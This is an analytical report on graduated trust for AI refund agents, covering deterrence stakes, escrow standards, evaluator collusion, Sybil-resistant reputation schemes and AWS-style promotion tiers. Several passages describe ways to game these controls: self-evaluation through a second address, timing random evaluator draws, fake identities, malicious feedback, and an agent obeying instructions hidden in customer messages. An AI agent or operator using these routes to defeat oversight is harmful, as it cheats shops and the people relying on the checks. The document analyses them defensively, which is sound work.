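The veteran overtakes the newcomer after about 55 clean refunds. After 150, it meets the 1-in-500 standard for the top rung, while an agent with no history would need 1,500. Each new clean refund makes it more likely that the new model matches the old one, and therefore that the old record still applies. At $4 per check, 150 checks cost the shop $600.

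These figures depend heavily on the shop's guesses. In Kang and colleagues' small experiment, two of the three possible model swaps made a measurable difference, so 50% may be too generous. The guess about error rates matters even more, because the shop assumes that a worse model is probably much worse. A new model that gets 0.5% of refunds wrong would have a 47% chance of passing all 150 checks. If the shop thinks a small decline is likely, it needs far more than 150 checks before it opens the top rung.

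A single mistake would also undo most of the veteran's advantage. If the veteran got one of the 150 refunds wrong, its limit would be about 2.7%, because a mistake is much more likely from a worse model than from one that matches a record of 3,000 clean refunds. The newcomer's limit with one mistake in 250 would be about 1.9%.

Until it has these results, the shop should start both agents at $20 and check every refund. If the veteran's provider had kept the old model and could prove it with attestations covering the whole period, the shop could immediately count nearly all of the 3,000 refunds, with some discount for new kinds of fraud. The same attestations would help the newcomer much less because it has only 100 refunds.

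## Setting the stake

Even a provider with a long, clean record may steal once theft pays better than honest work, but a large enough stake can make theft unprofitable. How large the stake must be depends on how much the provider could gain by stealing, how likely the shop is to catch the theft, and whether the shop can get its money back.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose the provider could steal an amount G. With probability p, the shop detects and proves the theft, and the provider loses its stake S. If the provider keeps the stolen money even when caught, the theft earns it G − pS on average, so it doesn't pay when:

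S ≥ G/p

On the top rung, the shop's exposure is $6,000. If the shop can prove 80% of thefts, the stake must be at least $7,500. It has to exceed the amount stolen because the provider loses nothing in the one theft in five that the shop can't prove.

A provider that is caught also loses future income, which reduces the stake it needs to post. If the lost income is L, the minimum stake becomes G/p − L. A provider that would lose $1,200 by starting again at the bottom would need to post only $6,300.

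If the shop recovers the money whenever it catches the thief, the provider gains only from thefts that go undetected. The minimum is then:

S ≥ (1 − p)G/p

For the refund agent this is $1,500. The table shows how quickly both amounts grow as detection gets worse, ignoring lost income.

| Chance of proving a $6,000 theft | Stake if the thief keeps the money | Stake if the shop recovers it |
|---|---|---|
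| 95% | $6,316 | $316 |
| 80% | $7,500 | $1,500 |
| 50% | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| 10% | $60,000 | $54,000 |

The shop can easily overestimate p, because catching the thief isn't enough if the stake is already gone. If a careful fraud takes three months to find and the provider can withdraw its stake after 30 days, the stake won't deter it. The stake has to stay locked after the agent's last action for as long as detection could plausibly take.

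*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a design for an economy of human-owned agents, uses a similar condition but adds the share of the stake lost for a proven offence. If that share is half, the refund provider must post $15,000. A provider could also show the same $7,500 to ten shops and steal $6,000 from each, so each shop needs a stake that only it can claim.

### Why a better reputation can make theft more tempting

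Gatta and colleagues show that an agent with a better reputation does not always need a smaller stake, even though it has more business to lose. In their model, reputation has two parts, each ranging from 0 to 1. The level, F, measures how good the agent's ratings are. The maturity, M, measures how much evidence supports those ratings, with recent evidence counting most. Together, F and M determine v, the volume of business that clients entrust to the agent.

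In the paper's simulations, v is the square root of F × M. An agent with a level of 0.9 therefore attracts a volume of 0.9 if its maturity is also 0.9, but only 0.3 if its maturity is 0.1.

In each period, the agent either works honestly or betrays its clients in a single theft. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on its volume, pays for the quality of its work, and bears the cost of tying up its stake. Better work improves its ratings and brings in more business later. If it steals, it takes a share of the business it is handling, loses its stake, and continues with a damaged reputation or a new name. A better reputation increases the future fees the agent would lose by stealing, but also the amount it could steal.

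The balance is easiest to calculate when reputation changes very slowly. Temptation, meaning the value of betrayal minus the value of honesty, then grows with reputation if this expression is positive and shrinks if it is negative:

(θ − κ)(1 − β) − f + aκ

- θ is the share of the volume that the agent can steal.
- κ is the stake it loses, as a share of the volume.
- β is the value today of a dollar earned next period.
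- f is the fee the agent earns on each dollar of volume.
- a is the cost per period of tying up one dollar of stake, such as lost interest.

Suppose θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, β = 0.9 and a = 0.02. With no stake, the expression is +0.01. For each dollar of volume, betrayal brings in 70 cents, while honest work earns a fee of 6 cents every period, worth 60 cents in total. With a stake of κ = 0.2, betrayal brings in 50 cents and honest work is worth 56 cents, so the expression falls to −0.006. The sign changes at κ = 0.125.

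Whether betrayal is profitable also depends on how hard it is to start again, so the sign alone doesn't determine it. In the paper's baseline, returning costs 5% of the maximum volume, and a new name attracts 1% of that volume. With those values and no stake, betrayal is profitable for any agent that attracts more than about 45% of the maximum volume, so the best-regarded agents cheat while those with modest reputations stay honest. A stake of about 7% is enough to make honesty the better choice for every agent, even though temptation still grows with reputation until the stake reaches 12.5%.

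The 7% figure assumes a patient operator. An operator that plans to close after this period ignores future fees and the cost of returning, so deterring it takes a stake of about 65% of the volume. The slow-change formula also assumes that a cheat practically never rebuilds its reputation, but the refund provider can do so in 60 days. Finally, the model assumes that every betrayal leads to the loss of the stake. If only 80% of cheats lost their stakes, the point where the sign switches would rise from 12.5% to 16.7%.

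Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically and measured the share of reputations (combinations of level and maturity) at which an agent gains by betraying. Larger stakes and greater patience generally reduced this share. It was also generally smaller when a cheat had to restart from almost nothing than when it could keep its old name with worse ratings, because a cheat that keeps its name also keeps its maturity. This is another reason not to average a proven theft into a long record.

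In one set of runs, reputation changed slowly and the stake rose in steps from nothing to 30% of the volume. Betrayal was profitable at some reputations when there was no stake, and a large enough stake eliminated it. The formula predicted the boundary well when each period's results had a weight of 0.1% in the agent's reputation. It became less accurate as the weight rose towards 20%, and temptation then increased with reputation over some ranges and decreased over others.

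### When the stake is too large

Tying up capital reduces the return on honest work. If a is greater than 1 − β, a larger stake can even increase the temptation to cheat for agents with the most business. Under the paper's assumptions, which keep the cost of the stake below the fee, this temptation never becomes strong enough to make an honest agent cheat. Gatta and colleagues warn that raising the stake beyond that limit, which they call over-staking, could defeat its purpose by making honest work unprofitable. They leave that case for later research.

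Poor detection can push a ladder into this range. With a fee of 6% and a cost of 2% per period, a stake of three times the volume uses up the whole fee. If the agent can steal 70% of the volume and the shop relies on the stake alone, deterrence requires a stake that large when p falls to about 23%. The shop would do better to spend money on catching more thefts.

A larger stake can also lower the quality of honest work. In the model, a larger stake never makes an agent that always stays honest try harder, and it may make the agent try less, because extra business earns it less. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents betrayal. They also suggest paying interest on the deposit, which makes honest work cheaper without reducing what a cheat would lose. Their suggestion of staking tokens that are hard to sell is riskier, because the shop may be unable to sell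 them when it needs compensation.

### Deposits, escrow and other forms of stake

The most direct form of stake is the provider's own deposit. If the provider could otherwise earn 5% a year on the money, a $7,500 deposit costs it $375 a year, or about $1 a day. A provider that earns an extra $20 a day on the top rung can afford this, but with 100 such clients it would have to lock up $750,000.

In *escrow*, the client's payment serves as the stake. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, a draft Ethereum standard for agent commerce, set out the steps:

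1. The client creates a job, names an evaluator and sets a deadline.
2. The client locks the agreed fee in a contract, and can no longer withdraw it.
3. The provider submits the work.
4. The evaluator either releases the fee to the provider or returns it to the client.
5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund.

Escrow lets two strangers trade without either trusting the other with the fee, and the provider needs no capital. However, if the evaluator does nothing, the provider goes unpaid for finished work. The provider also risks only its fee, which may be tiny compared with the harm. If the shop pays $1 per refund handled, the provider risks only $1 on a false refund that costs the shop $2,000.

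In one of the standard's own examples, a client gives an agent money to exchange for another currency, and an add-on contract passes the money to the agent as soon as the client funds the job. If the agent keeps the money and never submits anything, the client recovers the service fee but not the money.

A companion proposal, *ERC-8210*, would fill the gap by letting a provider lock its own capital against a specific job and by adding a claims procedure if the job fails. The lock would also prevent the provider from promising the same money to several shops. A progress update on *ERC-8210* (2026) reports that the specification was still waiting in July for Ethereum's editors to accept it.

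A *voucher*, someone who knows the provider, can put up a stake on its behalf. *Traxia* (Dogah, 2026), a proposed system for scientific publishing by AI agents, requires a human to vouch for the version history of any agent built on a proprietary model. The voucher stakes reputation and loses some of it if the history proves false. Vouching suits a newcomer with a good contact and little money, but it deters the provider only if the provider cares about the voucher's loss or has to repay it. Dogah acknowledges that collusion between the voucher and the operator remains an unsolved problem. The part of the design that would let agents stake reputation on one another's papers exists only as a proposal.

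*Insurance* is better at compensating the shop than at deterring the provider. If the insurer pays the full $6,000, a dishonest provider loses only its excess (the part of a claim it must pay itself) and perhaps access to cheap cover later. The excess alone would deter the theft only if the insurer set it at $7,500, more than the whole loss. The shop should also check who holds the policy, because liability insurance commonly excludes deliberate wrongdoing by the insured.

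Some designs let agents stake their reputation instead of money. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes this because agents that start without assets cannot post collateral. But a new agent has no reputation to stake either, and forfeited reputation cannot repay the shop. For an established agent, losing reputation means losing future business, which the deterrence condition already counts as L, so the shop would count the same loss twice if it also included reputation in the stake.

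### A penalty that depends on reputation

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, propose a network of auditors who check the reasoning of AI systems. The auditors post stakes and vote on whether each step is sound. The network scores human auditors from 0 to 1 and updates the score after every vote:

new reputation = 0.9 × old reputation + 0.1 if the vote matched the consensus

An auditor who disagrees with the consensus may lose part of the stake. If r is the auditor's reputation, the chance of a penalty is:

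p_min + (p_max − p_min)(1 − r)

In the paper's example, an auditor with a perfect reputation has a 20% chance (p_min) of being penalized for a dissenting vote, and one with the worst reputation has a 50% chance (p_max). An auditor gains 6 points for a vote that matches the consensus and loses 8 for a penalty.

Huang and colleagues assume that honest human auditors are wrong 30% of the time. Even with the worst reputation, such an auditor earns an average of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 points per vote. An auditor who always votes against the consensus loses an average of 4 points.

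The rule protects careful people from heavy losses over occasional mistakes, but it is weaker against someone who betrays the network once. At the worst reputation, a deliberately false vote leaves the auditor 7 points worse off, because they lose 4 instead of earning 3. At a perfect reputation, the average loss is only 5.3 points because the penalty is less likely. The auditors whom the network trusts most can therefore be bribed for the least. The loss also stays the same however much money depends on the vote. An operator's ladder should instead raise the stake as the exposure grows, even for a provider with an excellent record.

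### Who judges, and who judges the judges

Somebody has to decide that misconduct occurred before anyone can seize a stake. Under ERC-8183, the evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, with no appeal. For valuable jobs, Crapis and colleagues advise relying on evaluators with a reputation or a stake. Their sample code creates another problem by paying the evaluator's fee only when the evaluator approves the work.

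In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer of ERC-8210 described a fraud in which the provider controls the evaluator through a second address, approves its own empty work and collects the fee. The public record then shows a normal, completed job. In the reverse case, the client acts as evaluator, which the standard allows, and rejects honest work to get its money back.

Another developer's answer is to draw evaluators at random from a pool whose members have posted stakes and waited 24 hours. A contributor to the *ERC-8210* discussion reports that a mechanism for penalising evaluators has been live on a test network since 13 April 2026. The same implementation requires the client, provider and evaluator to use three different addresses, which stops only careless fraud because one party can own all three.

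Random selection is more useful, but a provider can exploit it if the draw happens too early. Evaluators with larger stakes are more likely to be drawn, so a provider that secretly holds 10% of the pool's stake would judge about one in ten of its own jobs. In the version the developers tested, the draw happens when the client funds the job. The provider can therefore see who will judge its work before it starts, and cheat only on the jobs it will judge itself. Drawing the evaluator after the provider submits its work would remove this advantage.

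Ruan and Zhang use a panel of at least five, and preferably seven, human adjudicators who each post a stake. On a panel of seven, each member stakes a seventh of the value at issue. A briber must win over five of them, which Ruan and Zhang estimate would cost at least 71% of that value. They conclude that bribery would be irrational, but this is true only if the briber can take less than 71%. A briber who could take the full value would still profit.

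The shop also has an interest in the verdict if it receives the whole stake. With a $7,500 stake and a proven loss of $6,000, it should receive no more than $6,000. The remaining $1,500 should go to someone with no say in the decision.

### Honest providers that lose their stakes

Mistaken penalties are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence. Suppose an honest provider would lose its stake with probability w. Cheating then adds only p − w to its chance of losing the money, so the minimum stake becomes:

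S ≥ G/(p − w)

If w is 10%, the refund provider's stake rises from $7,500 to $8,571. If the judge is as likely to punish honest providers as dishonest ones, no stake is large enough.

Huang and colleagues' example shows how many mistaken penalties a system may produce. An honest auditor who is wrong 30% of the time has an average reputation of about 0.7, so it loses stake on about 8.7% of votes. At the paper's rate of 60 votes an hour, that is about 125 penalties a day. The auditor still makes money because each correct vote pays 6 points. But a refund provider that earns $20 a day, or $7,300 a year, would lose money if it were mistakenly penalized $7,500 even once a year.

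The shop can reduce this risk by reserving the full penalty for acts of dishonesty it has defined in advance. For ordinary errors, it can charge the provider the cost of the refund. At an error rate of 1 in 500, this charge averages $4 for each $2,000 refund.

Deciding whom to blame is harder when several agents contribute to one job. According to a post in the discussion of *ERC-8183*, under ERC-8210 the client claims against the provider whose job failed, even if bad work from an earlier provider caused the failure. The client can protect itself by holding a separate guarantee from each provider, but this does little to protect an honest provider that received bad input.

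Automated tracing isn't yet reliable enough to solve this problem. Huang and colleagues report that their method identifies the original cause of a failure 70% of the time, compared with 54–63% for standard methods. A contract that relied on their method to take stakes automatically would miss the party at fault in three cases out of ten.

### Newcomers without capital

If p is 80% and thieves keep what they take, the three-day exposures of $300, $1,500 and $6,000 require stakes of $375, $1,875 and $7,500 on the three rungs. Most companies can afford $375, but an individual developer who works for twenty shops would need $7,500 to start on the bottom rung at every shop.

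The shop could build the stake from the provider's earnings instead. If it holds back $10 of fees a day, the provider has enough for the middle rung after 188 days. Until then, the provider has less at risk than the condition requires, so the shop should lower the daily cap on the bottom rung enough that its exposure matches the amount it has held back. Better checks help newcomers too. If the shop raises p from 80% to 95% and can reverse false refunds, the bottom-rung stake falls from $75 to about $16.

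### Harm larger than any stake

The deterrence condition compares the stake with what the provider gains, not with what the victim loses. A fairly small stake can therefore deter a theft that would do great damage, as long as the thief wants money and gains little from the damage. Carelessness is harder to deter because it always saves the provider something and rarely causes harm.

Suppose the provider can save $1,000 by skipping a security test, and this raises the chance that its agent leaks customers' addresses by one percentage point. If the shop could prove responsibility for 80% of leaks, it would take a stake of $125,000 to make the test worthwhile for the provider:

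$1,000 / (0.01 × 0.8) = $125,000

The shop can more easily demand the test results before it gives the agent access to addresses. For harms like this, a stake mainly pays the victims, as California's $5 million requirement does for driverless cars. Protection has to come from technical limits and human approval.

### Whether a fine on the operator changes the agent

The deterrence condition assumes that someone weighs the gain from cheating against the stake. Xu argues that nobody can shame an agent, imprison it or fine it "in any meaningful way". Ruan and Zhang therefore link every agent to a human owner, who pays the penalty and so has a reason to correct the agent's behavior.

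This makes sense for decisions that the owner controls, such as which model to use and how much to spend on tests. The stake has no direct effect on an agent that misreads an order or obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message, and helps in those cases only if it led the operator to take precautions. A large operator may also treat occasional penalties as a business expense if they cost less than fixing the fault.

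There is little direct evidence on how well this works. Ruan and Zhang designed an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents to test whether holding owners accountable improves the behaviour of the whole group, but their paper is a plan written before they had chosen the main language model. Xu envisions agents that hold their own money and act independently of people, which would remove the owner, the party that could learn from a fine.

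After a penalty, the shop should ask the provider what it has changed and rerun the cases the agent got wrong. If the agent makes the same mistakes, the stake has compensated the shop without making the agent safer, and the shop should lower the agent's limit even if the provider offers a larger deposit.

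## Keeping trust local

The refund shop needs 1,500 clean checks before it opens the top rung to an agent with no history. At $4 a check, that costs $6,000. Other shops may already have checked the agent's refunds, and if 30 of them had each checked 50, their combined record would be long enough. But the refund shop knows few of these shops, and the provider could have invented them all.

A public score would count reports from invented shops unless somebody filtered them out. With local trust, a shop starts from parties it has dealt with itself and gives weight to a stranger's report only if a chain of real dealings leads to that stranger. Invented shops that no real shop deals with therefore add nothing to an agent's score.

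### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted peers

EigenTrust is a well-known attempt to protect a global score. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious members answered requests with fake files.

Each member rates every other member by the number of good downloads it has had from them minus the number of bad ones, and counts a negative total as zero. It then divides each rating by the sum of all its ratings, so every member gives out one unit of trust in total. Reporting an enormous rating for a friend therefore gains nothing.

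The algorithm next weights each member's opinions by the trust that others place in that member. The first round takes in the views of friends, the second adds the views of friends' friends, and so on. After enough rounds, every member gets the same list of scores. Each score equals the share of time that someone wandering through the network would spend at that member, if they always picked the next member at random, in proportion to how much the current member trusts each one.

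A ring of cheats who trust only one another would trap the wanderer. EigenTrust prevents this by sending the wanderer back, with probability a at each step, to one of a few members whom the network's designers trusted from the start:

new score = (1 − a) × trust received from members + a × share as a pre-trusted member

Suppose honest members mistakenly give 2% of their trust to a ring that gives none back. With a = 0, the ring ends up with all the trust in the network. With a = 0.2, it ends up with about 7.4%, whether it has ten identities or 10,000. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers essential and warn that they must not belong to a ring.

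In simulations of EigenTrust, a ring of cheats that made up 40% of the network caused about 87% of downloads to be fake when members chose sources at random. With EigenTrust the figure was around 10%, and about half of that came from honest members' mistakes. Cheats did better when they divided the work, with some supplying only good files and passing the trust they earned to partners who supplied fakes. They then needed about 400 good uploads to get 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when each cheat mixed good and bad files.

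Newcomers are a weak point. They start with a score of zero, so the simulated network sent 10% of downloads to members with no score. An attacker can fill that pool with fake identities, discard each one after it sends one bad file, and crowd out honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new user solve a puzzle that a computer cannot, but this would not help in a market where honest members are also software.

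EigenTrust's scores are also a poor fit for a trust ladder because they are relative. They can show that one agent has more trust than another, but not that either gets fewer than 1 in 500 refunds wrong. EigenTrust also doesn't address a member that sends one harmful file in every hundred, which resembles the agent that handles 99 small refunds honestly and steals a large one.

### Why equal treatment invites fakes

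Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks, except useless ones such as a function that gives everyone the same score. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the participants are, as with an average of all ratings.

The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose provider V has a lower score than provider W. V creates a fake double of every participant, including W, and has the doubles rate one another as the originals do. The network now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric function must score both halves the same way, so W's double gets the same score as W. V controls that double, so it now has an identity rated as highly as W, without persuading any real participant to rate it.

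*Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), gives the stronger theorem that every symmetric ranking can be manipulated even if the attacker can add only one identity, so V doesn't always need a full copy.

The attack fails if the calculation starts from a particular participant. V can create a double of the refund shop, but the shop's calculation starts from the shop itself, not the double. EigenTrust gets a similar effect by treating its pre-trusted peers differently from everyone else, but everyone relies on those same starting points, whereas with local trust each relying party has its own.

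Some of these asymmetric methods provably resist manipulation. In *maximum flow*, each link can carry a limited amount of trust, and an agent's score is the most trust that can reach it from the relying party. According to Loiseau, fake identities cannot raise an agent's maximum-flow score, though they may still improve its rank. An agent can improve its rank by lowering a rival's score, for instance by cutting off trust that flows through it to the rival. Another method, PathRank, scores agents by the shortest chain of trust that leads to them, and it resists attempts to raise either score or rank. An agent on the shortest chain to a rival already ranks above that rival, so it gains nothing by breaking the chain.

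In a trust ladder, an agent's score usually matters more than its rank, because the shop sets each agent's limit separately. Both matter in a marketplace that lists agents from best to worst.

### Twenty units and 10,000 fakes

*AgentValve* illustrates the flow principle with a small network. A and C are honest, and B is an attacker. Two links lead from the honest agents to B's part of the network, each with a capacity of 10 units. B creates fake identities and connects them to one another with links of 1,000 units.

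Any trust that reaches a fake must first cross one of the two links, so the fakes together can draw at most 20 units at a time, even if B creates 10,000 of them. If a marketplace instead allowed 20 units to every identity with good ratings, those 10,000 fakes could draw 200,000 units. To get more than 20 units from the honest agents, B has to persuade one of them to extend more trust.

Researchers used this principle for other purposes before anyone applied it to AI agents. Ostra (2008) used credit between participants to limit unwanted messages, and SumUp (2009) used flow to limit how much fake voters could influence the ranking of online content. Bazaar (2011), designed for online marketplaces, calculated the maximum flow between a buyer and a seller through past transactions and treated a purchase as safe only if the flow exceeded the price. It set aside capacity equal to the price while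 the purchase was pending, and deleted that capacity if the buyer reported fraud.

Bazaar relied on a central marketplace to keep the accounts. AgentValve, published in October 2026, uses a smart contract instead, which is a program that runs on a blockchain.

### Reserving trust for each payment

In this design, each link has a capacity in the currency of the payments. To pay a provider, a buyer needs one or more chains of links that lead to that provider and together have enough free capacity. A payment works as follows:

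1. The buyer gets a route from a pathfinder, a program that anyone can run.
2. The contract checks the route, because the pathfinder may be dishonest or out of date.
3. In a single step, the contract sends the money to the provider and reserves the same amount of capacity on every link of the route.
4. The buyer later gives positive, neutral or negative feedback, and the contract releases or deletes the reserved capacity.

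The reservation stops two simultaneous payments from relying on the same trust. The money goes directly to the provider, not through the agents in between.

In the paper's example, agent E pays 5 units to agent C. E has no link to C, but E trusts B, an ordinary participant here, and B trusts C, so the route is E → B → C. The table uses an assumed starting capacity of 10 for each link.

| Stage | E → B | B → C | E → C |
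|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | 10 free | 10 free | No link |
| Awaiting feedback | 5 free, 5 reserved | 5 free, 5 reserved | No link |
| After positive feedback | 10 free | 10 free | 5 free |
| After neutral feedback | 10 free | 10 free | No link |
| After negative feedback | 5 free | 5 free | No link |

Positive feedback creates a direct link, so E can pay C up to 5 units next time without going through B. Negative feedback shrinks both links on the route, so E trusts B less, although B did nothing except trust C. This is harsh on B, but it gives agents a reason to be careful about whom they trust. If E gives no feedback before a deadline, the contract treats the feedback as neutral.

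A new provider has no incoming links, but it can buy one from a *trust root*, an agent that the system assumes to be honest from the start. The provider pays a non-refundable fee and receives a link of equal capacity. A fee of $20 buys $20 of trust, and splitting it among many fake identities buys no more. Each root also has a budget for these links. A new buyer can also make its first payment through a root if the root has enough capacity towards the chosen seller.

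### What the bounds cover

*AgentValve* proves that the honest agents' combined exposure at any moment is at most the total capacity of their links to dishonest agents. Losses over time can exceed this bound. If buyers fail to recognise a fraud before the feedback deadline, the contract releases the capacity and the provider can use it again. With a capacity of $20, a deadline of one day and three days to detection, the loss can reach $60. The deadline should therefore be longer than the detection time, but a longer deadline also ties up honest agents' capacity for longer.

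The bound also does little to stop a provider from cheating real customers. Each satisfied payment adds its full value to the capacity of the direct link, and this capacity does not fade with time. After fifty honest jobs at $20 each, a provider could take a single $1,000 payment from the same buyer and deliver nothing, without needing any fake identities.

The exposure here is only the price of the service, which, as with escrow, may be much smaller than the harm. To use this method for a trust ladder, the shop would have to reserve capacity equal to the refunds the agent may issue.

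Malicious buyers can also delete trust between honest agents by leaving negative feedback. An attacker first needs a link into the honest part of the network, which it can get only by paying an honest seller and leaving positive feedback. Suppose it gains a $100 link this way and routes can have up to ten links. It can then send $100 to an accomplice along a chain of honest agents and leave negative feedback. This deletes $100 of capacity on each of the eight links between honest agents, or $800 in total.

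The general proof shows that this damage is at most the attacker's payments to honest agents, multiplied by one less than the maximum route length. But the attacker can lose much less than it pays, since it receives whatever it bought and might even get a refund. It can also tie up capacity without complaining, by letting each payment wait until the deadline and then making another.

### How AgentValve performed

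The researchers built a test network from Ethereum transfers between 29 January and 2 August 2026. They kept only payments between owners of registered agents, which left 1,055 owners, 1,628 links and 12,527 transfers. They assumed every payer was satisfied, so the network probably contains more trust than the real one would.

In the Sybil test, they added up to 10,000 fake identities to selected parts of this network and compared the protocol with two global rules. One raised an agent's limit based on its number of good ratings, and the other based on the reported value of its dealings. With 10,000 fakes, both rules allowed 10,000 times the original exposure, while AgentValve's exposure stayed the same. This confirms that the software enforces the bound, but the comparison is rather easy to win because neither global rule had any protection against fakes.

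The test of malicious buyers is more informative. On the Ethereum network, the damage averaged at most 3.6 times the attackers' payments, far below the theoretical limit, because narrow links restricted how much trust the attackers could delete. On artificial networks built to be as vulnerable as possible, the damage reached that limit.

The cheapest payment, over one direct link, costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in blockchain fees, depending on how busy Ethereum is, or about three times as much as a plain token transfer. At the prices the paper uses, a route of eight links costs about $0.11 to $0.56, and feedback costs extra. These fees are reasonable for a $200 job but not for the average x402 payment of 26 cents. Most payments could use a direct link, since 87% of the transfers in the data were between parties that had dealt with each other before.

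The main drawback is refused trade. The researchers tried 100 payments of at most about $12 each between owners connected by some chain of trust. Even with the loosest limits on routes, which allowed eight paths of up to ten links, the protocol refused half of the payments. It refused 44% because the network lacked capacity and 6% because the limits on routes were too tight. With at most four paths of up to six links, it refused 59%.

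These were the favourable cases, because only 1.8% of all possible pairs had any chain between them. Those chains were also fragile. When every link counted equally, removing the most important one disconnected nearly 12% of the connected pairs, and removing the top 50 disconnected about half.

The protocol does much better on a denser network. On an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, it accepted every payment under the loosest limits and 85% under the tighter ones. Crowding can still cause refusals. When 1,600 buyers at a time competed for the same few links on a smaller artificial network, using slightly outdated routes, only about 37% succeeded even after retrying. So the design could suit a busy market with many overlapping relationships, but today's market of registered agents is not like that.

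### The price of starting from oneself

A relying party with no past dealings has no starting points of its own. It can borrow someone else's, as new buyers do with AgentValve's roots, but it then depends on whoever chose them. A dishonest root can extend trust to any number of fakes, and the proof then no longer holds. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse conjecture that no reputation system can at once resist Sybil attacks, do without trusted parties and apply generally.

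Local trust also uses less information. A global score can include a report from the one shop that caught the refund agent stealing last week, even if the refund shop has no connection to that shop. A strictly local calculation would ignore this report along with the fake ones. It would also hurt honest newcomers, because a good provider whose first customers are all outside the refund shop's circle looks the same to that shop as a provider with no customers.

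A small shop can therefore lose more by ignoring strangers than by listening to a few liars, especially on the bottom rung, where a bad choice costs at most $300. On the top rung, refusing an unknown agent takes only some staff time, while a false public record could cost the shop $6,000. The shop thus has a reason to let public scores influence which agents it tries, but to require local evidence before it raises the limit.

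### Shared records, separate judgements

Relying parties can share their records without agreeing on one score. Kamvar and colleagues suggested that each member could mix the global score with its own experience to avoid a peer that had treated it badly but served everyone else well. Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* shows that a system can serve several groups with incompatible tastes at the same time, with a guarantee for every group of honest users.

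Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, tested a personal rating that uses only public payment records. Suppose the refund shop has paid a data seller $100. Another shop has paid the same seller $60 and the refund agent $40. The chain from the refund shop to the agent counts only as much as its smallest payment, so it adds $40 to the agent's rating. A fake shop can pay the agent a million dollars and get the money back, because the provider owns both. But the fake shop adds $40 to the rating only if it also pays the data seller at least $40 of real money.

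A test on 66 million x402 payments from March to August 2026 measured how often the personal rating ranked first the new provider that a buyer went on to pay. The best version did so for 22.8% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for ranking providers by their number of customers. Counting only the customers who shared a provider with the buyer, regardless of how much they had paid, was right for 23.2%, but an attacker could reach first place for all 813 test buyers for $358. Doing so under the best version of the personal rating would cost $8,259, or 20% of what those buyers had spent.

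Despite that average, reaching first place for the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, costs only $291. An attacker would pay $291 for a chance to steal $6,000, so a rating like this can help the shop choose an agent to try at $20 but should not give it access to the top rung.

The attack costs also depend on the attacker owning none of the providers the buyer already uses. If the provider behind the refund agent also ran the data seller, its fake shops could pay the data seller and get that money back too. In the best version of this attack, each additional fake shop could then raise the rating for little more than transaction fees.

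The test also measures what buyers chose next, not whether they were happy with it. It covers only 813 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day snapshot, the ones who in the following 30 days paid an established provider that was new to them. A buyer gets no ratings until they make their first payment.

For refunds, the most useful shared record would show, for each check, which configuration handled the refund, who checked it, how, and what they found. Each shop could then apply its own weights. Some shops will hesitate to publish this record because it reveals whom they do business with, but they could share it only with shops they know.

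The refund shop could limit how much any one source counts. Suppose it credits each of the five other shops it knows with at most 150 clean checks of the agent's current configuration, and gives no credit to shops it doesn't know, however many there are. The five can together supply 750 of the 1,500 checks it needs, which saves it $3,000. If one of them turns out to be a front for the provider, the refund shop still has 1,350 real checks, and the upper limit on the agent's error rate rises only from 0.20% to 0.22%.

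The shop should do the other 750 checks itself, even if it knows enough shops to cover them. A provider may take more care with large customers than with small ones, and that difference will not show up in the large customers' records.

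## Rules for promotion and demotion

The shop needs a rule for deciding an agent's rung from its clean checks and its provider's deposit. The rule should treat evidence and stake as separate conditions, because a deposit doesn't make up for an agent that misreads orders, and the shop can't use a clean record to recover its losses from a theft. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that a promotion cannot rest on evidence that has expired or been contradicted.

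### A design from AWS

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* contains one of the more complete sets of rules for promoting and demoting agents. The design is built from services that AWS sells, and the post reports no results from using it.

The system gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each. Every agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests.

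| Tier | Score range | Permissions | Promotion into the tier | Demotion out of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0–40 | Read and list only | – | – |
| T2 | 41–70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions | 46 | 41 |
| T3 | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review | 76 | 71 |
| T4 | 91–100 | Full access, with an audit afterwards | 96 | 91 |

An agent moves up a tier only if its score stays above the promotion threshold for the whole window. The promotion threshold is five points higher than the demotion threshold, an example of *hysteresis*. Without this gap, an agent whose score moved between 70 and 71 would keep changing tiers.

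A weighted average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose an agent scores 100 on everything except accuracy, and the accuracy score is the percentage of tasks it gets right. It can enter T4 with 8 errors in its last 50 tasks and stay there until it has made 18. The refund shop, which can tolerate errors in only 2% of $200 refunds, would need a separate minimum accuracy score.

AWS sets a separate minimum for the safety score, and an agent that falls below it moves down immediately, whatever its other scores. If operators reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, its safety score cannot exceed 70. A safety score of 70 lowers the overall score by only 6 points, so an otherwise perfect agent would still score 94 and stay in T4 unless it fell below the safety minimum, which the post does not specify. Operators also have few proposals to reject in T4, where they only audit actions afterwards.

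The system also mixes a small share of invented cases into the agent's traffic. It checks whether the agent used the expected tools in the expected sequence and avoided forbidden ones. This would catch a refund agent that paid without looking up the order, but it might miss one that looked up the order and refunded the wrong amount.

AWS sets no minimum time in a tier, and a busy agent could complete 50 actions in an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) requires at least two, four and eight weeks at its three lower levels before promotion, which gives slow complaints time to arrive.

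### How a poor agent gets 50 clean actions

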